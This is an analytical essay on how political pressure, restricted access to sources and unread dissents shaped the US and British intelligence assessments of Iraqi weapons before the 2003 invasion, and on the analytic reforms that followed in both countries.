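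Officials pressed analysts hardest about Iraq's links to al-Qaida, but their repeated questioning seems not to have changed the CIA's judgements. The agency continued to judge that Iraq and al-Qaida had probably had several contacts in the 1990s but no formal relationship, and that there was no evidence of Iraqi help with an al-Qaida attack. The Senate committee thought these judgements reasonable.

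Rockefeller told the Senate in 2008 that Feith's office had tried to shape the CIA's analysis of terrorism and, when that failed, had written an alternative analysis that attacked the agency for not accepting a link between Iraq and the September 11 attacks. The office presented this analysis to senior policymakers, and in February 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that it had acted inappropriately in doing so. Rockefeller was hardly neutral, and he complained that Roberts had abruptly ended the committee's own investigation of the office in July 2004. But the inspector general worked for the department he was criticising, which makes his finding harder to dismiss as partisan.

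Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment, counted the separate Pentagon unit and senior officials' demands for raw intelligence among many departures from normal practice that were hard to explain except as pressure. Both are good evidence of what the officials wanted, but they do little to show that the analysts gave way, because the officials would not have needed a separate unit if the existing analysts had done so. Leaders who preferred the Pentagon's version of the intelligence on al-Qaida can't claim that the CIA misled them about it.

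The agencies pushed back on terrorism but not on weapons, probably because they had already concluded for themselves that Iraq had the weapons and so needed no pressure to say so. They may instead have conceded on weapons so that they could hold out on terrorism, but that is speculation.

### Going along

Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) notes that Pillar coordinated all of the agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005. In a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, he accused the administration of politicising the intelligence process. He described an influence that came mostly from analysts anticipating what policymakers wanted. Dozens of analysts might each make a judgement slightly less nuanced, almost without noticing. He thought they did this partly to avoid the unpleasantness of giving policymakers unwelcome papers. Reports that suited the administration's policy also passed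 the agencies' internal review more easily.

*Politicizing intelligence?*, a hostile commentary on the article in the Christian Science Monitor, turned this last point against him, arguing that if the pressure came from inside the agencies, they had politicised themselves. That is partly fair, and it should count against the managers who let convenient papers through. But the managers could only lean towards the White House's view because they knew what it was. Rockefeller complained in 2004 that the most senior officials had "already forcefully and repeatedly stated their conclusions publicly" while the analysts were still working (Los Angeles Times). Cheney announced his conclusion in August, and he could have foreseen that it would be awkward to give him a different one in October.

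Pillar had a part in the failure he was judging, and an explanation that included the White House suited him. The best evidence that officials anticipated what policymakers wanted comes from people with less at stake in the argument. Patricia Wald, a former federal judge who sat on the WMD Commission, describes it in *Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald 2006). Officials at the Department of Energy rejected the theory that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for centrifuges, and said so in the NIE, but they "went along" with the broader judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't.

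Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on that broader judgement. If Energy, which knew more about centrifuges than the agencies in the majority, had joined it, readers of the NIE would have had much more reason to doubt that Iraq had a nuclear programme at all. The officials may have exaggerated their earlier doubts, since such doubts had become respectable by the time they spoke. But they were also admitting that they had kept quiet about a war, and because this reflected badly on them, they are less likely to have made it up.

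The commission's finding of no politicisation is odd, given that it had this testimony. Slate's *The Big Idea*, which takes the tubes as its main example, argues that the commission's own report was enough to refute the finding. The commission's wording fits the testimony only if taken literally. It denied that analysts had changed judgements in response to pressure, and the Energy Department went along without needing to be pressed.

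Analysts who resisted political pressure may have feared for their careers. According to Prados, Undersecretary of State John Bolton pressed in the summer of 2002 for the removal of officials who would not clear the most extreme claims in his speeches. Those claims were about countries such as Cuba and Syria. Wald cautions that accounts of the episode varied considerably. Prados thinks analysts working on Iraq could reasonably have concluded that resisting would put their jobs at risk. This is plausible, but he names no analyst who did conclude it.

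The Carnegie Endowment describes a more direct case. The CIA's weapons analysis centre forced out an analyst who had pressed, from Iraq, for a reassessment of the agency's claims about chemical weapons. The commission called this bad management, while Carnegie thought political considerations had obviously prevailed. Since the analyst was in Iraq when he pressed for the reassessment, his removal must have come after the invasion, so it can't explain the NIE. It may explain why the agency was slow to admit its mistakes.

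### The Downing Street memo

On 23 July 2002 Blair discussed Iraq in Downing Street with senior ministers, officials and the heads of the armed forces and the intelligence services. His aide Matthew Rycroft wrote the record, which PBS News Hour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005) reproduces in full. "C", the head of SIS, had just returned from Washington and reported that military action was now seen there as inevitable, that Bush wanted to justify it by the combination of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

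Smith, the reporter who received the leaked record, identifies C in *The Downing Street Memos* as Sir Richard Dearlove and says Dearlove had been talking to George Tenet, so Dearlove was well placed to know. Critics of the war treated the sentence as proof that the White House had corrupted the intelligence. Wald was less impressed, because the memo gave no details of who had said what to whom. The sentence is also Rycroft's summary of Dearlove's summary of what the Americans had told him.

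"Fixed" could mean rigged, or that officials in Washington were selecting and arranging material to support a decision already made. The rest of the record fits the second meaning better. The participants asked what would happen if Saddam used the weapons on the first day of the war, or against Kuwait or Israel, so nobody at the meeting seems to have concluded that the weapons were an American invention. The memo also predates the NIE by more than two months, so it can't describe how the agencies drafted the estimate.

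The record of the meeting is much better evidence that the policy came before the case for it. Jack Straw said that Bush seemed to have made up his mind, but that "the case was thin", since Saddam was not threatening his neighbours and had less capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. The meeting concluded that Britain should plan as if it would take part in any military action. So before they commissioned the September dossier, ministers knew that the evidence for treating Iraq as an exceptional danger was weak.

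### How the dossier was made

The dossier began in February 2002, when Blair's office asked for a paper to inform the public about weapons proliferation in Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. The JIC thought Iraq was the least serious proliferation threat of the four. Straw saw a draft in March and suggested putting Iraq first and writing more about it. He thought the paper needed to explain why Iraq was an "exceptional threat" and did not quite do so yet (Iraq Inquiry).

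On 18 March 2002 Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, decided to publish a paper on Iraq before one on other countries. Four days later he received advice that the evidence would not persuade the public of an imminent threat, and the government postponed publication. The Iraq Inquiry found that the new focus on Iraq did not result from any sharp change in what Iraq could do or intended to do.

Straw didn't ask anyone to alter a judgement. But the original paper also covered three other countries, and readers could have noticed that Iraq looked less dangerous than they did. His decision to limit the paper to Iraq removed that comparison. Ministers are entitled to decide what a government publication covers, and by doing so they can change the impression it gives without altering any of the intelligence.

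By late August the press was speculating widely that Britain and America had already decided on war, and on 3 September Blair announced that the dossier would be published. The Iraq Inquiry says the dossier was intended to "make the case" for urgent action to disarm Iraq and to win the support of Parliament and the public. Blair's office made John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, responsible for producing it. On 5 September Blair's office asked SIS whether it had any more material to include. SIS issued a further report on the 11th, which the drafters used but Jones's experts never saw.

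The request was a mild British example of one-directional questioning, since material that weakened the case would not have helped with such a document. The timing doesn't prove that the request produced the new report, and the inquiry did not say it had. But a service that knows its prime minister needs evidence within days has less reason to be sceptical of the intelligence it receives.

Dearlove's evidence is mixed. He told the inquiry in 2010 that he had worried about the dossier for a very long time, because SIS's substantial picture of Iraq's weapons came from history rather than current intelligence. He was surprised at how much material the drafters had assembled in the completed draft. He also said he had been happy with the text as a statement of what SIS believed when it was written (*Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*). He did not describe anyone forcing him to accept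 something he thought false.

Sir John Chilcot's inquiry likewise found no evidence that anyone had included intelligence improperly or that Downing Street had improperly influenced the text. Lord Hutton had left slightly more room for doubt. Hennessy, writing for the British Academy, notes Hutton's view that wording suggestions from Blair's press staff may have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett, and compares it to a verdict of "not proven".

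### Publishing under the JIC's name

The JIC's name gave the dossier the authority the government wanted. Scarlett himself had asked for the JIC to be the author, according to The Independent. Butler's committee concluded, with hindsight, that making the authorship public was a mistake, and that as a result "more weight was placed on intelligence than it could bear".

Readers who cannot check a claim judge it partly by who vouches for it. If the dossier had come from Blair's office alone, people would have read it as a government's argument for its own policy and discounted it somewhat. JIC officials had worked on the dossier, which was intended to persuade, but the committee's name suggested that people with no stake in the policy had weighed the evidence on both sides. This led readers to trust the dossier as they would a neutral assessment, although the intelligence behind it was as thin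 as before.

Putting the JIC in charge of the dossier also made it less able to check the government's claims. Scarlett had to help the government present its case while protecting the accuracy of the assessments. Butler's committee thought this had strained his ability to maintain normal standards of neutrality. The best argument for his taking charge is that the text might have been more cautious than if he had left the drafting to Campbell. But once the JIC owned the dossier, its members could not easily tell Parliament that it claimed too much. Later reforms tried to separate assessment from advocacy for this reason.

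The CIA's public white paper of October 2002 was supposedly a declassified version of the NIE, but Prados found a draft from July, two months before the senators requested the estimate. The draft had the same illustrations and much of the same argument. Every change he found between the draft and the published paper strengthened the charges against Iraq, and the changes closely followed comments from Feith's office. The white paper also dropped fifteen of the NIE's forty caveats, according to Wald. If Prados has the sequence right, policy officials shaped what the CIA told the public, though that doesn't show they shaped what the agencies told the president.

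### The estimate nobody wrote

The effect of political demand on the secret assessments cannot be measured, because no one knows what the same analysts would have written if their governments had not been considering war. Dissents that analysts considered but decided not to write are also unavailable, unless the analysts mention them later, as the Energy Department's officials did.

Earlier assessments offer some evidence on whether political demand shaped the later ones. The Iraq Inquiry records that British officials had assumed since 1991 that Saddam was keeping some chemical and biological weapons. The American agencies became more alarmed about biological weapons after Curveball appeared in 2000, when Bill Clinton was still president. Analysts therefore didn't need George Bush or Tony Blair to persuade them that Iraq had weapons. The German service believed it too, although its government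 opposed the war.

Political demand better explains how certain the assessments became in 2002, but there are other possible causes. The September 11 attacks had made analysts everywhere afraid of missing a threat, the tubes and the tanker trucks seemed to be new evidence, and the NIE's drafters had nineteen days. Analysts' anticipation of what policymakers wanted probably added to the certainty, though it is difficult to say how much. Supporters of this explanation should be careful, because analysts who bend without noticing will deny that they did, so their denials neither refute the explanation nor support it.

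On this evidence, leaders can still say they believed Iraq had weapons because they relied on the analysts. That defense is weaker when it comes to the certainty of the 2002 assessments, because officials had made doubt more awkward to express by announcing their conclusions in advance. It fails for the dossier, because Blair's government had asked for a document that would make its case and so can't claim to have been misled by it.

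## What leaders could have checked

A president or prime minister could read an assessment himself, ask which experts disagreed with it, question the people who wrote it, and have them review it when new evidence arrived. He could not interview an Iraqi defector or judge the strength of an aluminium tube, but these checks required neither technical training nor the name of a secret source. In 2002 and early 2003, they would have shown which parts of the case were in dispute or poorly supported, though not that Iraq had no weapons.

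### The aluminium tubes

At the start of the Bush administration, the American agencies agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear weapons programme. In early 2001, The New York Times reported in 2004, they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. They obtained samples from a seized shipment and began to argue about what the tubes were for.

The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges. A rotor is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in the lighter atoms a bomb needs. One centrifuge separates very little uranium, so a plant connects thousands of them. The Department of Energy, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted the tubes as bodies for its 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

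| Feature of the tubes | What pointed to centrifuges, in the CIA's view | What pointed to rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Very hard and strong, as a rotor has to be | Iraq had declared in 1996 that it used the same alloy in its 81 mm rockets |
| Dimensions | Close to those of two old centrifuge designs | Too narrow and thick-walled for a good rotor, and identical to those of Iraq's rocket bodies |
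| Precision | Greater than a rocket needs | Less than Iraq had required for earlier centrifuges; inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy a design |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which the NIE considered high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

The Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that rotors this narrow could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to enrich enough for one bomb a year. A prototype with a carbon-fibre rotor, which Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 war, had four to five times the capacity. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and no country trying to acquire a bomb had operated so many. An army that fires rockets in large numbers could easily use that many tubes.

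The CIA's analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and that old aluminium designs were the only ones it had made work without much foreign help. According to an account of the CIA's side in National Review, the agency assembled a "red team" from Oak Ridge of people who had built centrifuges, and they judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. Each side could therefore cite experts from the same laboratory. The account adds that an Iraqi agent tried to recover the seized shipment by claiming that the tubes were for racing-car parts in Lebanon. His claim doesn't show that the tubes were for centrifuges, because UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying them for any purpose, and he had just as much reason to lie if they were for rockets.

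The NIE recorded the dispute. In *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the Energy Department's dissent is one sentence in parentheses: it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented at more length. It accepted Energy's technical judgement and added reasons that a reader without engineering knowledge could follow. Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that did not suggest they were for centrifuges, and had taken unusually little care to hide the purchases. The bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, so it refused to estimate when Iraq would complete one.

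Asking which experts disagreed, and deferring to them, would not have settled what the tubes were for. The nuclear specialists doubted that they were for centrifuges, but the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on conventional weapons, thought they were a poor choice for rockets. The center's view made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges.

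He could still have asked both groups what they had compared the tubes with. The Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing 81-millimetre rocket, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. Iraq had copied that rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency rejected the suggestion in early September 2002 because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

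The White House had some warning. The CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed, but added that they all accepted the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. That is a weak point, since tubes that could be used in centrifuges could also have been meant for something else. According to The New York Times, Condoleezza Rice's staff had heard about the Energy Department's doubts almost a year before she said on television that the tubes were only really suited to nuclear weapons programmes.

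According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee later concluded that the information the agencies had at the time indicated that the tubes were for a rocket programme. That may be a little too firm for the autumn of 2002, when the Army's specialists still disagreed. But by then anyone who asked could have learned that the people best able to judge the main evidence for an Iraqi bomb were divided over it. Britain's JIC was more careful, noting that it had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme.

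Asking about dissent would have helped much less with chemical and biological weapons, because the NIE's key judgements record no agency disputing that Iraq had them. They do record the Air Force's disagreement about the purpose of Iraq's unmanned aircraft.

### The report that the experts did not see

In Britain, dissent was missing partly because SIS kept its report of 11 September 2002 secret from Brian Jones's experts, the people best qualified to judge it. The report played a major role in persuading the JIC that earlier reports of Iraqi chemical and biological weapons production were right.

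SIS limited the intelligence on chemical weapons production to a very small circle of senior readers. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, as telling Lord Butler's committee that the service was developing a new source, expected the early period to be very sensitive, and wanted as few people as possible to know that he existed. The committee sympathised with the wish to protect the source. SIS's own technical experts had also looked at the intelligence report and taken a preliminary view that the service should issue it.

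Restricting access to the report was a reasonable precaution, but it left Jones unable to answer his superiors in the Defence Intelligence Staff. He and his chemical weapons expert objected that the dossier was too certain. Their superiors thought the report justified the certainty, but Jones could not examine it. Lord Butler's committee accepted that senior officials may sometimes take a broader view than their technical experts, but it did not think this report was a good enough reason to do so here. The Iraq Inquiry agreed that the relevant experts should have seen the report.

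Blair could have checked the production claim without assessing its source, which he was not able to do. He could have asked whether the government's own chemical weapons specialists had read the intelligence behind the claim and agreed with the wording. They had not read all of it, and two had objected to the wording. Officials could have told him this without revealing anything about the source.

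A prime minister who consulted Jones would still have expected to find chemical agents in Iraq, because Jones himself thought Iraq had probably continued to make them. But the prime minister would have had trouble writing "beyond doubt" after hearing that his own experts had doubts. Later reforms gave analysts a clearer way to raise such objections, but in September 2002 much depended on whether a minister thought to ask.

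### Who read the estimate

Before the Senate voted on the war, every senator and any aide with a security clearance was entitled to read the secret NIE. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* says they had ten days to read its 92 pages. Even the three days that Rockefeller complained of would have been enough to read them.

Most senators seem not to have read the whole estimate. In 2007 The Hill contacted senators who had taken part in the vote, including the 69 still in office. Of those who answered, 22 said they had read all of it, 38 said they had not or could not remember, and six declined to comment; another 30 did not reply. The Washington Post had reported in 2004 that only six senators read it, citing a log they had to sign, but the intelligence committee said in 2007 that no such record existed. A former senior staff member told The Hill that the number was certainly below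 ten. The figure of 22 may be too high, since senators had an obvious reason to remember reading the estimate once the war had gone badly, but some who did not reply may also have read it.

Lawmakers who had not read the full report usually defended themselves by saying they had been briefed. John Kerry, who voted for the war, told The Hill that he read the summary and got the rest "straight" from senior administration officials. Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat who also voted for it, said everybody gets summaries of such reports.

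Having read only the key judgements at the front of the estimate is a better defence on the aluminium tubes than it sounds, because those pages said that the Energy and State departments disagreed with the majority. But a senator who stopped there would have missed the State Department bureau's opinion, in an annex on page 84, that the claims about uranium from Africa were "highly dubious".

A senator who relied on the CIA's public white paper would have learned about neither dissent. The Carnegie Endowment found that where the agencies disagreed about the nuclear programme, the paper gave only the view of "most analysts". The secret version said "we assess" that Iraq had begun making chemical agents again, and the public one stated this as fact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate committee criticised such systematic changes more harshly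 than mistakes made in haste. One of its examples was the passage on chemical stocks, where the public version dropped the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information".

The Parliament of Australia published a copy of the key judgements with the words missing from the public version underlined. Any senator with both documents could have made the same comparison in October 2002, without knowing any chemistry. It would have shown that somebody had taken out the doubts, which was a reason to be careful with everything else the public paper claimed.

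Senators who read the estimate voted on both sides. Bob Graham, the Democrat who chaired the intelligence committee, voted against the war and cited the estimate's dissents, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Patrick Leahy told The Hill that the estimate's findings were enough to make him vote no. Joe Biden also said he had read it, and he voted for the war, which the Senate approved 77 to 23. The Republican Pat Roberts said the estimate was why he believed Iraq had the weapons. Graham was already well informed and Roberts sat on his committee, so we can't tell from these cases how reading the estimate would have affected other senators' votes.

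Both reactions were reasonable. The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and readers had no way to tell that the claim about mobile germ plants came almost entirely from one man. Reading the estimate would have helped more in judging the nuclear claim, which was more frightening and was the one in dispute.

Members of the House of Commons could not make this check. The Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that the government's own papers were foremost among the sources MPs had in March 2003. An MP who looked further would have found a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies and the CIA's white paper. The committee judged that both gave largely the same history of Iraq's weapons as the dossier, but few people disputed that history, and the CIA's paper omitted the dissents. The committee later asked to see the JIC's assessments and was refused, and it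 conceded that it could not know whether the intelligence was faulty.

### Questioning the analysts

Colin Powell tried harder than most leaders to check his case. He spent days preparing with CIA officials, but his UN speech still included Curveball's claims about germ-weapons plants. Analysts who are asked whether they are sure will say how confident they are, and these analysts were very confident.

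"How do we know?" is a more useful question. The NIE cited Saddam's personal interest in the aluminium tubes as a sign that they were important to him. This came from a single report by a foreign intelligence service. One CIA officer at the meeting thought the foreign service's officer had made the remark about Saddam, but another CIA officer remembered the conversation differently. A president who asked how the agencies knew about Saddam's interest would have found only two people's conflicting memories of one conversation. He could also have asked whether any American had ever questioned Curveball.

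General questions could also expose how much the nuclear case depended on the tubes. In mid-January 2003 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, asked what evidence, apart from the tubes, made the analysts think Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This was a good question for someone with no knowledge of centrifuges, because the answer would show what was left of the case without the disputed evidence.

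He got a poor answer. The CIA's analysts sent a paper that cited "fragmentary" reports of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in several African countries. The paper left out an October warning from the State Department's bureau, which had told the other agencies that it seriously doubted the Niger documents were genuine. Officials who asked similar questions for the National Security Council and the Secretary of Defense's office got answers that also left out the warning.

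Questioning was not enough when the same agency made the claim and answered the questions about it. The chairman could have sent the CIA's paper to the State Department and asked what was wrong with it. An aide could have done this in an afternoon, and State's intelligence bureau had already written down most of its objections.

Leaders could also have learned something by questioning the Energy Department's position. During the drafting of the NIE, the senior officer for nuclear programmes asked Energy's representative how the department could reject the tubes as evidence and still conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. He later said that he had not fully understood the logic. Without the tubes, Energy's evidence consisted of magnets that it could not connect to a nuclear programme, other equipment with ordinary uses, some scientists whom Iraq had brought back together, and the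 story about African uranium. A president who heard that list from the government's best nuclear experts might well have wondered why they had agreed with the majority.

People could hear the briefings and reach different conclusions. Russ Feingold, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, looked at a draft of the estimate in a closed hearing and attended the briefings. He told The Hill that he was unconvinced afterwards that Iraq's weapons programme posed an imminent threat. He did not claim to have recognised that the intelligence was wrong, and a listener could doubt that the threat was imminent while still accepting that Iraq had the weapons.

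### What the inspectors' failure to find weapons meant

Iraq's record gave analysts good reason to distrust its denials. Terence Taylor, a former UN chief inspector, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Iraq had repeatedly admitted things only when it was certain inspectors had already discovered them. Gary Samore, who had served in the Clinton administration, said everyone had believed in the 1990s that Iraq's obstruction meant it was trying to keep some capability. When inspectors returned in November 2002, a leader could therefore reasonably start with a strong belief that they would find something.

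By the end of February, inspectors had made more than 760 visits and found no stockpiles. The less likely they were to miss weapons that existed, the more this should have changed a leader's mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader is 90% sure Iraq has stockpiles. He thinks a search would miss real stocks 30% of the time, and the search finds nothing. Imagine 100 countries in Iraq's position. Ninety of them have stocks, and the search misses 27 of these. The other ten have nothing, so the search finds nothing in any of them. That makes 37 empty searches, of which 27 are in countries with hidden weapons:

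0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.27 / 0.37 ≈ 73%

The leader should still think Iraq probably has weapons, but the chance that it has none is now more than one in four, up from one in ten.

Now suppose a second leader has the same starting belief but thinks Iraq is so good at concealment that the search would miss real stocks 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.855 / 0.955, or about 90%, so the failure to find anything has barely changed his belief. Both leaders did the arithmetic correctly and disagree only about how well Iraq hides things.

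Leaders should therefore have questioned the assumption about concealment, preferably before the inspections started. A minister could have asked the JIC how likely the inspectors were to find something by the end of February if Iraq had what the dossier described. If the JIC had said they would almost certainly find nothing, an empty search could not have counted for or against Iraq. If it had said they had a good chance, it would have had to lower its confidence when they found nothing.

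The JIC evidently thought that inspections could succeed. According to the Iraq Inquiry, it wrote on 11 October 2002 that a good flow of intelligence from inside Iraq, supporting tougher inspections, would be "central to success". When the inspections turned up nothing, however, the JIC attributed this to Iraqi concealment and the difficulties of inspection. Analysts had expected such difficulties beforehand, but they never said how many empty searches it would take to change their minds.

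Repeated empty searches should greatly reduce a leader's belief if each is an independent test. On the first leader's assumptions, a second empty search would reduce his belief to about 45%, and a third to about 20%. But the 760 visits amounted to far fewer than 760 independent tests, because a government that could hide its weapons from one team could probably hide them from the next. Visits to places the agencies had named were more informative. Inspectors found no weapons work at the vaccine institute that the NIE had named, which counted against the intelligence that had singled it out, though it did not rule out weapons elsewhere.

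A country would deny having secret weapons whether or not it had any, so Iraq's denials should not have counted as evidence either way. The British government still treated them as more evidence of deceit.

Something similar happened with the declaration of its weapons programmes that Iraq submitted on 7 December 2002. According to *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure*, American papers that reviewed it made only two points about nuclear weapons: Iraq had not explained the aluminium tubes, which the papers assessed as suitable for centrifuges, and had not acknowledged trying to get uranium from Niger. The papers' titles called them a "U.S. analysis", but they left out the State and Energy departments' dissent about the tubes. Eleven days after the declaration, the JIC made the September dossier's judgements part of its own test of Iraq. So the two governments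 judged Iraq's honesty partly by whether it admitted to things that their own earlier assessments had wrongly claimed.

The nuclear claims were the easiest to revise. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. His agency had also recognised the Niger documents as forgeries almost as soon as it examined them. Leaders could take these findings seriously without trusting Saddam, because an outside body with its own nuclear experts had examined the two best-known pieces of evidence and agreed with American experts who had already objected to them.

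Hans Blix's reports should also have led Britain to review its assessment of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry thought his report of 14 February, which exposed a growing difference between his position and the American and British assessments, might have prompted a review. It wrote that his report of 7 March, which changed the view that Iraq was preventing the inspectors from doing their work, "should certainly have prompted a review".

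The JIC did not review its judgements about Iraq's weapons after 9 September 2002. Ministers never asked for a review, and the JIC never suggested one. The JIC kept writing about how Iraq was treating the inspectors and how it might use its weapons if attacked. Neither the JIC nor the policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons or programmes, or considered whether Saddam might have changed course when he faced an American invasion. The JIC also failed to recognise how much of its case it had inferred from his past behaviour.

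There was time for a review. The Cabinet agreed to the war 31 days after Blix's February report, and the American agencies had produced their estimate in 19 days. An honest reassessment would probably still have concluded that Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons, for the same reasons as before. But it would have expressed less confidence, and it would have had to address what further inspections might show.

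That last part would have mattered most for the decision. By early March the inspectors were reporting that Iraqi co-operation was improving, though it was far from perfect. France, Germany and Russia believed that inspections could continue, but the American government was not prepared to let them. A prime minister with a fresh assessment that Iraq *probably* had weapons might still have joined the invasion, but he would have found it much harder to explain why it could not wait for the inspections that were testing that claim.

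## The rules changed after Iraq, and how they have held

Since the invasion of Iraq, both governments have written rules about much of what went wrong. Most of the rules govern how analysts do their work, and very few how leaders use it.

### What Britain changed

In March 2005 the British government published its reply to Lord Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors, giving a remedy for each criticism that it thought needed one. SIS, which had failed to check its agents' reports properly, appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the quality of reporting and the evaluation of sources. The intelligence agencies also agreed on standard terms for describing a source.

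*A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) traces the weakness in checking to well before the merger of 1994. SIS began to weaken its checking side in the mid-1970s, and in 1979 it put the checkers and the officers who ran agents under one director. This could help checkers get to know an agent better and spot a fabricator sooner. But officers grow loyal to the agents they run, and the checkers were there to counter that loyalty. The government's reply mentions "revised line management arrangements" without describing them, so outsiders can't tell whether the checkers regained their independence.

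SIS and the defence analysts agreed on a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people when necessary, so that experts like Brian Jones would not again miss seeing an important report. Defence analysts also gained a nominated officer they could take professional concerns to. JIC minutes now record minority views, and if the JIC can't agree, its chairman notes the dissent on the front of the assessment.

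That last rule would probably not have helped Jones, even if it had covered the dossier. His chief sat on the JIC and agreed to the text, so the committee's chairman would have had no dissent to note. At best, Jones's doubts would have reached the minutes, which a prime minister is unlikely to read.

The "Assessment Base" box is more promising. It describes the extent and depth of the evidence and, according to Sir John Scarlett's testimony in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, appears on the same page as the key judgements. A minister who reads only that page now sees how thin the intelligence is. In 2002, the American drafters didn't admit how thin their intelligence was until well after their conclusions.

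The government enlarged the JIC's drafting staff by about a third and added a standing team to review and challenge assessments, though that team also had to write regular papers on unstable countries and coming threats. A new Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis took charge of methods and training. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the head now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts.

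Drafters are also instructed to review past judgements whenever they write a new assessment. The JIC kept writing about Iraq in early 2003, so the same instruction then might well have led to the review that ministers never requested.

Butler wanted the JIC's chairman to be "demonstrably beyond influence", and thus probably in his last post, and the government accepted this. A parliamentary committee later asked for a firm policy that chairmen should not be seeking promotion. The government replied that every chairman since November 2005 had held the rank of permanent secretary, the highest in a department, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot inquiry* (2018). This didn't quite address the committee's concern, since someone of that rank can still want a better job.

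Chilcot's report led the Ministry of Defence to issue further guidance in *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for officials who plan military operations. It is built around a ten-point "Chilcot Checklist". It tells officials to ask whether anyone has challenged their assumptions and when they will review the policy. They should worry if politics or military planning, rather than events, is shortening the time for a decision, much as happened in March 2003. It also says they have a "duty to invite and offer challenge", and that managers must never sideline anyone who offers it.

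Roberts, in *Virtuous Decision-Making in War*, thought the handbook "merely scratches the surface" of Britain's poor record in such decisions. The handbook is meant for officials, but several officials had doubts in 2002, and the harder problem was getting a minister to hear them.

### The American standards

The American reforms began with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The National Intelligence University writes that Congress was responding to the September 11 attacks and the October 2002 estimate, which had expressed confidence in its judgements without explaining what that meant. The act required regular evaluation of the agencies' analysis, including whether it expressed uncertainty properly. It also created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies. The director's office (ODNI), quoting the act, says it had to make somebody responsible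 for keeping finished intelligence "independent of political considerations".

The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access and motives. They should separate the intelligence from their own assumptions and point out any assumption that a judgement depends on. They should assess plausible alternatives and name the indicators that would change their minds.

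An analyst who followed these rules in 2002 would have written that the claim about recent chemical production depended on the tanker trucks, and explained how the claim would change if the trucks carried water. He would also have stated in advance which inspection results should make readers doubt that Iraq had weapons. That requirement would have mattered more than any other new standard in the weeks before the invasion.

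The rules work only if analysts notice their assumptions, and people seldom list an assumption that all their colleagues share. The requirement to consider alternatives helps somewhat, because an analyst who has to write a paragraph on why Iraq might have disarmed must at least think about that possibility.

Britain's equivalent, the UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, is a little softer. British analysts "may" state explicitly that a judgement depends on an assumption, whereas American analysts "should". British analysts should understand what follows if the assumption is wrong, while American analysts should explain it to the reader.

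An American analyst who thinks politics has distorted a paper can complain within their own agency and then, confidentially, to ODNI's ombuds. The ombuds operates independently but reports to one of the director's deputies. That arrangement, though sensible for complaints about a supervisor, is much weaker for complaints about the director.

### Putting numbers on "likely"

A word like "probably" misleads if the writer means 55% and the reader understands 90%. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages as early as 1976, but the US and UK now use fixed phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British scale, called the Probability Yardstick.

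| American terms | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
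| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

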